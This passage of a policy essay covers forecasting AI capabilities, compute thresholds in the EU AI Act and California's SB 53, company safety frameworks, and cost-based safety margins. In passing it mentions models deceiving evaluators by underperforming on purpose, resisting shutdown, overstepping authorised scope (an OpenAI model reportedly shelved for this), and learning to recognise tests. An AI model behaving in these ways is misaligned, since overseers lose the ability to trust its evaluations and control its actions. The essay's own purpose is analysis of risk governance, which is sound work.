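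Researchers can't safely create some situations, such as a real opportunity for a model to do enormous damage, so they have to judge the explanation by its other predictions. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compares this with EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who shows no outward signs of illness because the EEG has a pattern that earlier cases have linked to one. Researchers could build a similar record for a deception probe by comparing its readings with cases in which they later established whether the model had deceived someone.

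However, successive AI models may differ from each other more than patients' brains do. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on models that think this way and miss one that deceives more subtly. A developer should therefore repeat the validation for each new model, and give less weight to results from older models as the models change.

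### Forecasting the next model

A developer that must choose the security for an untrained model six months ahead can apply interpretability methods only to earlier models, because the new one has no weights to inspect yet. The results may not carry over to the new model.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, gives a reason to doubt that a model's internals could predict much about its behaviour, even once the model is finished. It argues that an advanced AI system and its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, which means that no calculation can predict what the system will do faster than running it in the same environment. If so, only simplified models could make predictions that hold in new conditions, and these predictions would be limited in scope.

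A commenter replied that a safety decision may need only limited predictions. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it searches for moves and values positions could predict that it will win. A capability forecast is similarly limited, since the developer wants to know whether the model can break into a network, not which commands it will type. For a finished program, though, playing a few games would be quicker. Knowledge of mechanisms would be most valuable for programs that nobody can run yet, if it showed how their mechanisms will develop with more training.

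The interpretability successes that Google DeepMind lists concern models that already exist. They include discovering that models plan ahead, working out what a model learned in fine-tuning, and finding causes of deception or resistance to shutdown. The capability forecasts with the best test results, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 and those of the forecasting network NeuNeu, relied on compute, loss, earlier scores or the probabilities that models assigned to words. None of these inputs describes a mechanism, so the success of these forecasts is not evidence that knowing the mechanism would help.

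Researchers could test whether interpretability improves a behavioural forecast by adding an internal measurement to it. Suppose small models solve none of the hardest hacking tasks, but researchers intervene on the models' internals and find that larger ones increasingly use an internal record of which computers they have broken into. If an earlier skill appeared once a similar record became reliable, this trend might help predict the new skill while the scores are still zero. The researchers would write down forecasts with and without the internal measurement, then compare both with the scores of models they hadn't used to fit either forecast.

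The comparison should include the best behavioural alternative, such as Patel and colleagues' measure of the probability a model assigns to each step of a worked solution. If the internal measurement doesn't improve on the behavioural forecast, the developer can skip the internal measurement, at least for this purpose.

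## How laws and company safety frameworks use predictions

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety work, and neither requires anyone to explain how those models work internally. Companies' safety frameworks also rely on predictions, mostly to decide when to test a model and when to have safeguards ready. These laws and frameworks differ a good deal in what happens when a prediction is wrong.

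### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to this figure from the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments.

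Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with the common approximation

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and another 2 trillion tokens would take it over. A lower figure, 10²³, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines allow exceptions to it in both directions.

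The California Legislature's *SB 53* sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes such risks as outcomes that could lead to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

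A threshold T is a predictive model with a single input, C, that classifies an AI model as dangerous if C > T. It makes two kinds of error. Suppose a regulator could somehow learn that 10 of 200 AI models are dangerous (the numbers are invented).

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

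Raising the threshold avoids flagging 27 harmless models but misses an additional three dangerous ones. No regulator can fill in this table for real models, because nobody knows which of them are dangerous.

In the EU, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary work, but can argue that the model is an exception, because the Act only presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add a dangerous model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but somebody has to notice the error first. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output that the model handles.

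California has no such remedy. The bill's sponsors removed all models below the compute threshold to answer opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore stay outside the law until legislators acted. The law also gives companies above the threshold lighter duties if they have less revenue, although revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is.

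### What training compute leaves out

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many well behind the frontier. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and review it periodically.

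Whether raising the compute threshold is a good idea depends on what the threshold is meant to predict. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that it is meant to capture the most advanced models. If so, it should rise as those models use more compute. But a model that can help someone shut down a power grid is still dangerous after a stronger one appears. Better training methods also reduce the compute that a given skill requires, as they did for the 13-billion-parameter models whose attainable mathematics score rose from 3% to 94%, so a threshold meant to track an absolute level of danger might have to fall.

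Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to verify them. Some developers could stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, if the regulator counts only the compute used to train the small model.

A more basic problem is that people keep making models more capable after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the training thresholds in EU, US or British policy covers inference compute, the compute used to run a model. In his illustrative example, a skill that requires 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers once might require only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

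Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide these later improvements into three kinds, with examples of each:

- Inference: DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems built around a model: Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
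- Restricted assets: a government could combine a model with classified data. Nobody outside can measure the effect, but other research found that specialised data sets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

These examples show that capability can grow a lot without more training compute, but not how often such growth would have changed a model's legal class. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 are both large models, and a benchmark win is weak evidence of equal danger. Goemans and colleagues think complex systems gain more from a strong base model than from a weak one. If that is right, training compute still helps predict how capable a model could become once people add tools, even though it doesn't measure the tools.

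Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Regulators can apply it before a model exists, at almost no cost, and leave finer judgements to later tests. Ansari agrees that thresholds are useful as a first filter. Goemans and colleagues want other kinds of regulation to supplement rules about models, not replace them.

The reply is convincing for false positives, since tests can clear a harmless model that the filter has flagged. It is much weaker for false negatives, because a model that the filter passes over may never get the tests:

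P(danger found) = P(flagged | dangerous) · P(tests reveal it | dangerous and flagged)

In the invented table, 80% of dangerous models are above the 10²⁵ threshold. If tests detect the danger in 90% of those, the chance of catching a dangerous model is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With the 10²⁶ threshold, the chance is 45%, and even perfect tests would raise it only to 50%, because half of the dangerous models are below the threshold. A threshold used as a first filter should therefore be low, and the regulator needs another way to find dangerous models below it.

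### What developers forecast for the EU

The EU also asks developers for forecasts more directly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers of models with systemic risk can comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Companies that sign it must define tiers for each major risk, based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that their models haven't reached.

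Companies must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The developer in the hacking example could estimate a 50% chance by June and a 90% chance by the following March. Companies must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

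The Code contains several other duties to look ahead:

| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| At chosen points during development and use | Run quick tests, triggered for example by time, training compute or inference compute |
| Before release | Report which conditions would invalidate its safety case, how it will develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ |
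| At least every six months for its most capable models | Update the report, unless an exception applies |
| At least every 12 months after release | Check whether its safety framework suits the models it expects over the next 12 months |

Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office about changes that matter for managing risk, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities. A month or two can matter. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the tasks models can do will become 2.6 times as long between two half-yearly reports and about 7 times as long between two annual checks. This makes the quick tests important, but each company chooses when to run them.

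The tier forecasts are most useful for preparing safeguards. Under the Code, a company has to consider both the current and expected capabilities of its models when it chooses its security measures. Choosing these measures is an umbrella problem, for which a forecast is enough. The Code also tells companies to act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a company can't wait for a finished model to fail a test before acting.

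No measure in the Code penalises a company for a wrong forecast. This is partly sensible, because a penalty for late warnings would encourage companies to predict danger too readily. But a company could also write "between three months and five years", give reasons, and never be wrong. Under the Code, a safety margin should take account of how accurate similar assessments were in the past, which gives companies a reason to track the accuracy of their forecasts.

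The AI Office could also check the accuracy of companies' forecasts. If ten companies each gave an 80% range for four risks, it would have 40 forecasts, and about 32 of the outcomes should fall inside the ranges. Checking them would take time, because the Office can't score a forecast until a model crosses the tier or the range expires. The errors would also be related, because a surprise such as the recent acceleration affects every company at once. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the Commission has discussed structured forecasting methods with the signatories and is considering aggregate forecasts across the industry. An aggregate could help, as the COVID-19 ensemble did, provided the companies don't all copy the same trend line.

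Another part of the Code relies on benchmark scores. A company can skip some work, including independent external testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

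Scores alone would be a poor basis for this exemption, because a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. The requirement to consider known differences helps, because the company has to ask whether the causes behind the old result still hold, but it doesn't cover differences that nobody knows about. If the older model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another comparison or do the full assessment, so one mistaken judgement could affect several models during that time.

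### How companies decide when to test

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, so a method that achieves the same result with half the compute doubles effective compute. The rule relied on a prediction that no model would go from clearly safe to dangerous within a single fourfold step; if one did, the tests would come too late.

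A 2024 revision kept the fourfold increase as a trigger and added a second one for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. This partly addressed the problem that compute doesn't measure such improvements. According to the company's page on the policy, the third version, which took effect in February 2026, is built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work. A report can cover more evidence than a fixed trigger, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because people can disagree about whether a report is good enough, while anyone who knows a model's effective compute can tell whether it has met a fourfold trigger.

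Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the framework's 2025 versions, the company sets an alert threshold below each level, so that its early-warning tests should raise an alert if a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. To choose the threshold, the company has to predict how much the model could improve between rounds, through better tools as well as more training. If it underestimates that improvement, a model can pass one round of tests and cross the level before the next.

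The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A test of the finished model would come too late for the Critical level, so OpenAI has to decide on those safeguards from a forecast or early results.

Some frameworks also make a company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses,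 under which a company may consider going ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Such a clause asks for the right kind of quantity, since release is a causal decision:

marginal risk = E[harm | we release] − E[harm | we don't release]

However, each company estimates the second term itself. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and the chance of a disaster is 10% if at least one model is available and zero otherwise. Each company that expects the others to release can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. All five then release, and together they create the 10% risk. Better capability forecasts wouldn't help, because the only error is that each company treats the others' decisions as fixed.

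### Two decisions at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cyber capability. At the start of September, with those controls already in place, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI justified the controls by what the model might be able to do, and the decision didn't depend on knowing how the model would do it. But one correct warning is little evidence of how often such warnings are wrong, since a company that issued a warning about every model would also have been right about Astra.

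OpenAI's second decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This finding concerns propensity. The reported evidence is behavioural, and the article doesn't mention any analysis of the model's internals.

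Behavioural evidence was enough for OpenAI to stop the release. A few clear failures show that a model can behave badly, so OpenAI didn't need to know why the model overstepped its authority to see that releasing it would be risky. Suppose, for illustration, that agents overstepped in one test session in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million customer sessions could produce about 10,000 cases. Even if the rate in real use were ten times lower, there would still be about 1,000.

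OpenAI would need stronger evidence to reverse the decision. A retrained model that passed the same tests might only have learned to recognise them, so the company would also want evidence from steering or from monitored use by a small group.

### Whether any rule requires interpretability

Neither the EU thresholds nor the Code requires a developer to explain a model's behaviour mechanistically. California requires companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose their methods. The levels in the three companies' frameworks mostly describe what a model can do, so behavioural tests can show that a model has reached one.

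The Code comes closest to requiring mechanistic explanation. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people, but no interpretability method. Companies must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including its activations and gradients "as appropriate", but evaluators don't have to examine the model's internals. The Code also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk, which companies must consider when they identify risks.

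The Code's existing text could lead to a stricter duty. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. If steering or a similar method became the best established way to detect this, a company that relied on ordinary tests alone would struggle to claim it had met the standard.

Supporters of mechanistic understanding could reasonably want more than this. Barrett and colleagues, for example, think nobody can justify a deployment decision without sufficient understanding. Companies could not currently comply with a law that required a full explanation, and requiring only some interpretability work might lead to reports full of named features that predict nothing. A regulator could ask for something narrower, such as the rates of misbehaviour with and without steering, which companies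 could produce with today's methods.

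## Setting a threshold that allows for forecast error

A safety margin is the distance below a danger level at which a developer puts safeguards in place, to allow for forecast error. A developer can turn the EU Code's advice on such margins into a number by using a rule that meteorologists have used since the 1950s to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. The rule requires an estimate of the forecast's error, but not an explanation of how the AI system works.

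### The cost rule

Suppose that safeguards cost c, that a dangerous model without them does harm L on average, and that they remove a share e of this harm. If p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, the expected costs are

without safeguards: p · L
with safeguards: c + p · (1 − e) · L

Safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

p > c / (e · L)

The values of c, L, e and the forecast error below are illustrative. With c = 1, L = 50 and e = 1, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 2%. If the safeguards remove only half the harm (e = 0.5), the threshold rises to 4%, because the expected benefit of acting halves while c stays the same.

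L is an average that includes the cases where nobody misuses the model. If an unprotected dangerous model has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that costs 5,000, then L = 50. c and L must cover the same period, so a developer that counts the cost of safeguards for one month should count the expected harm from one month without them.

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* applies the rule to weather forecasts. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, a user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers protection that only reduces the loss, which e accounts for here. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to AI systems' answers. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not one that costs 40%.

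### From a probability to a margin

The developer still has to convert the 2% into a distance from the danger level. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that someone with a 10% trigger should act when the forecast's 90th percentile reaches the level that matters. With a 2% trigger, the developer should use the 98th percentile instead.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a known level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 4 points. The 98th percentile of a normal distribution is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so

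margin = 2.05 · σ ≈ 8.2 points

Any model whose forecast is less than 8.2 points below the danger level needs safeguards. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, the forecast enters this range 6.6 months before it reaches the danger level. If strong security takes six months to build, the developer has to start more than a year before the forecast reaches the danger level.

| Forecast error | Margin | Time at 15 points a year |
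|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 4 | 8.2 points | 6.6 months |
| Normal, standard deviation 8 | 16.4 points | 13 months |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 4 | 13.9 points | 11 months |

The second row shows the margin the developer needs if its true error is twice what it thought. The Student t distribution in the third row resembles a normal distribution in the middle but makes very large errors more likely. Half of all errors are smaller than 2.7 points under the normal distribution in the first row and smaller than 3.1 points under the Student t. A developer with ten past forecasts could hardly tell these two distributions apart, yet the Student t requires a margin 5.7 points larger.

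### When the trend may break

These margins all assume that the next model follows the same trend as the models behind the forecast. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the trend breaks, perhaps because of a new training method, and a 50% chance that the model is dangerous if it does. Then

P(danger) = 0.05 · 0.5 + 0.95 · P(danger | trend holds)

The first term alone is 2.5%, which is above the 2% trigger, so the developer should use safeguards even if the old trend puts the model far below the danger level. A more precise estimate of that trend can't change this. To justify going without safeguards, the developer would need evidence that the chance of a break is below 4%, or that the chance of danger after a break is below 40%. With a 3% chance of a break, for example, a margin is possible again, but it is 10.3 points instead of 8.2.

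The 50% figure is a strong assumption. It might suit a new frontier model, but a model with a thousandth of the compute would probably be harmless even after a break.

Developers can get some evidence about breaks from behaviour, such as how often past trends broke, or whether a new training method produces surprises in small models. Mechanistic knowledge is another possible source. Suppose researchers look inside small models and early checkpoints for signs of a coming break, with a method that would detect 60% of breaks and never gives a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a break falls to

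0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

and a margin of 9.3 points is enough. If the method would detect only 9% of breaks, the chance falls only to 4.6%, and the developer should keep the safeguards on. Sparse autoencoders recovered 9% of the known features in artificial data, so the lower figure isn't absurdly pessimistic.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a trend-break test for AI systems that automate AI research. An evaluator measures progress, estimates the usual trend, and checks whether a new model departs from it. The test could give a regulator a common standard, but it can detect a break only after the model that caused it exists, so the developer would learn of the break too late for that model, though in time for the next one.

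### What an explanation is worth

The rule can also be used to estimate the value of research into how models work. If a better explanation cut the standard deviation of the forecast error from 4 points to 2, the margin would shrink from 8.2 points to 4.1, and the developer could wait another 3.3 months before paying for safeguards.

If safeguards cost $10 million a month, the saving is $33 million. Research that costs $20 million is worth funding if it is sure to succeed and finishes before the original trigger date. If it finishes two months after that date, it saves only 1.3 months, or $13 million, and the developer loses money. The developer also loses money on average if the research has only a 50% chance of success. The developer also has to compare interpretability with other ways to reduce the error, such as training more small models.

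Halving the standard deviation saves nothing when the trend has a 5% chance of breaking, because the developer needs safeguards either way. Knowing for certain whether the trend will break would save far more. For a model that the old trend puts far below the danger level, the developer could then use safeguards only in the 5% of cases where the trend breaks, which would cut its average cost from 1 to 0.05. No research offers that certainty, but a developer in this position should fund work on why skills appear suddenly before funding work that makes a smooth curve slightly more accurate.

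### Margins in nuclear power

American nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. If a reactor loses its coolant, its emergency system has to keep the metal tubes around the fuel from overheating. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the tubes' calculated temperature to 2,200 °F. An operator can calculate it using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or using a realistic simulation with an estimate of its error.

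For realistic simulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts in its guidance a 95% probability of staying within the limit. The cost rule would give the same figure if c/(eL) were 1/20, but the NRC chose it mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice. The remaining 5% applies only after a reactor has lost its coolant, which is rare, whereas an AI developer that copied the 95% would be accepting a 5% chance that its model is dangerous now.

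The pessimistic method included a fixed margin for measurement error. From 1974, operators had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, reports that NRC staff searched the records and found no clear basis for the extra 2%. They concluded that it allowed for errors in measuring power. In 2000, the NRC let operators use a smaller margin if they could show that their instruments were more accurate.

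The NRC estimated that a typical plant that used the smaller margin to raise its power by 1% would gain between $9.8 million and $26 million over its remaining life. It put the cost of the analysis and changes to the plant at roughly $10 million to $15 million, so better measurement was a good investment for some plants but might not have been for others. Duke Energy later used better measurement to get 1.7% more output from a reactor at its Catawba plant, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy’s Catawba Reactor*.

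Physical understanding also helped justify the change. As Travers explains, experiments simulating a loss of coolant suggested that the pessimistic method overestimated peak temperatures by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power shifts the peak by only about 15 °F, so the NRC could relax the power margin without much risk. This is a good precedent for funding research into explanations, since studying how an accident unfolds revealed how cautious the old rules were. But unlike AI training methods, reactor physics stays the same from year to year.

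*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most mature safety-critical industries check a system against criteria set in advance, while many AI developers rely on marginal risk and measure it from different baselines.

### Objections to the rule

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows L. Anterola and colleagues estimate it for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of additional successful attacks by the damage from each, and adjusting for how widely the developer releases the model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They describe most of their other inputs as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to give a number.

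A developer that can't estimate L can still work out how large it would have to be to justify a precaution. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) recommends reporting the highest ratio of a policy's cost to the harm from the bad outcome at which the policy is still worth adopting. In the hacking example, if the errors are roughly normal, the forecast of 62 tasks implies about a 27% chance that the model reaches 70, the number that would attract a thief. Strong security is then worth buying if it costs less than 27% of the harm it would prevent. Managers may be able to agree on whether it does without agreeing on L.

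How much an error in L matters depends on the tail of the forecast error distribution. The table keeps c = 1, e = 1 and a scale of 4 points, and leaves out the trend break.

| Harm L | Trigger | Margin, normal | Margin, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 3.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 2% | 8.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 500 | 0.2% | 11.5 points | 32 points |

Underestimating L by a factor of ten makes the margin 3 to 5 points too small if forecast errors are normally distributed. If they follow a Student t distribution, it can make the margin 18 points too small, which is more than a year of progress. The objection is therefore serious for the largest harms, where L is hardest to estimate and the tail of the error distribution matters most.

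Another objection is that average loss is the wrong measure for catastrophes. A farmer who follows the rule every night will save money over many frosts, but a society can't make up for an irreversible disaster with savings from other years. Stephenson (2025) shows in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* that the best policy depends on which losses the forecaster wants to minimise. His example is a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should accept false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard to minimise the average loss, but on 23% of them to minimise the losses in unusually bad months.

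The objection is a good reason to set a lower trigger, but not to abandon triggers. A government could decide that the probability of danger without safeguards must never exceed 0.1%, whatever the safeguards cost. If forecast errors are normally distributed and the trend doesn't break, the margin would then be 12.4 points. To apply this limit, the developer would still need a forecast and an honest estimate of its error.

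A developer can dishonestly shrink its margin by claiming a smaller forecast error than it has. Anterola and colleagues warn that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check, so a company with weak triggers pressures its competitors to weaken theirs. Like the NRC, regulators could set a large default margin and let a company reduce it only by demonstrating a smaller error. They should also ask how many forecasts the claim is based on. If ten independent forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could still be as high as 6.6 points (a 95% upper bound for normal errors), which would require a margin of 13.5 points.

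The NRC's experience suggests further precautions. The NRC rejected a proposal from the nuclear industry's trade group to let a plant offset unusually large measurement errors with the caution built into other parts of the calculation. It also requires operators to report within 30 days any error they find that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F. Even an approved claim can turn out to be wrong. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC let the Fort Calhoun plant raise its power in January 2004, but in May the operator asked to return to the old limit because the new flowmeter might be inaccurate.

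Finally, waiting has drawbacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. If the company slows capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability, but people are exposed to the risk at each level for longer, and customers wait longer for better services. The model's probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions, so a developer can't use it to decide how long to wait, but can use it to identify which drawbacks to include in c. If these drawbacks double c from 1 to 2, the trigger rises to 4%, and the 2.5% from a possible trend break no longer justifies the safeguards by itself.

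A low trigger also produces many false alarms. When the probability of danger is exactly 2%, 49 of 50 alarms are false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the cost rule with a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning:

expected cost after a warning = q · c + (1 − q) · p · L

With c = 1, L = 50 and a 20% chance of danger, the expected cost is 1 if everyone complies and 5.5 if only half do. A developer can reduce the number of expensive false alarms by setting a separate threshold for low-cost safeguards. Suppose extra monitoring costs 0.1 and removes a fifth of the harm. It is worth using when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1 / (0.2 × 50), or 1%. With monitoring in place, the remaining harm is 40, so the expensive safeguards are worth adding only above 1/40, or 2.5%.
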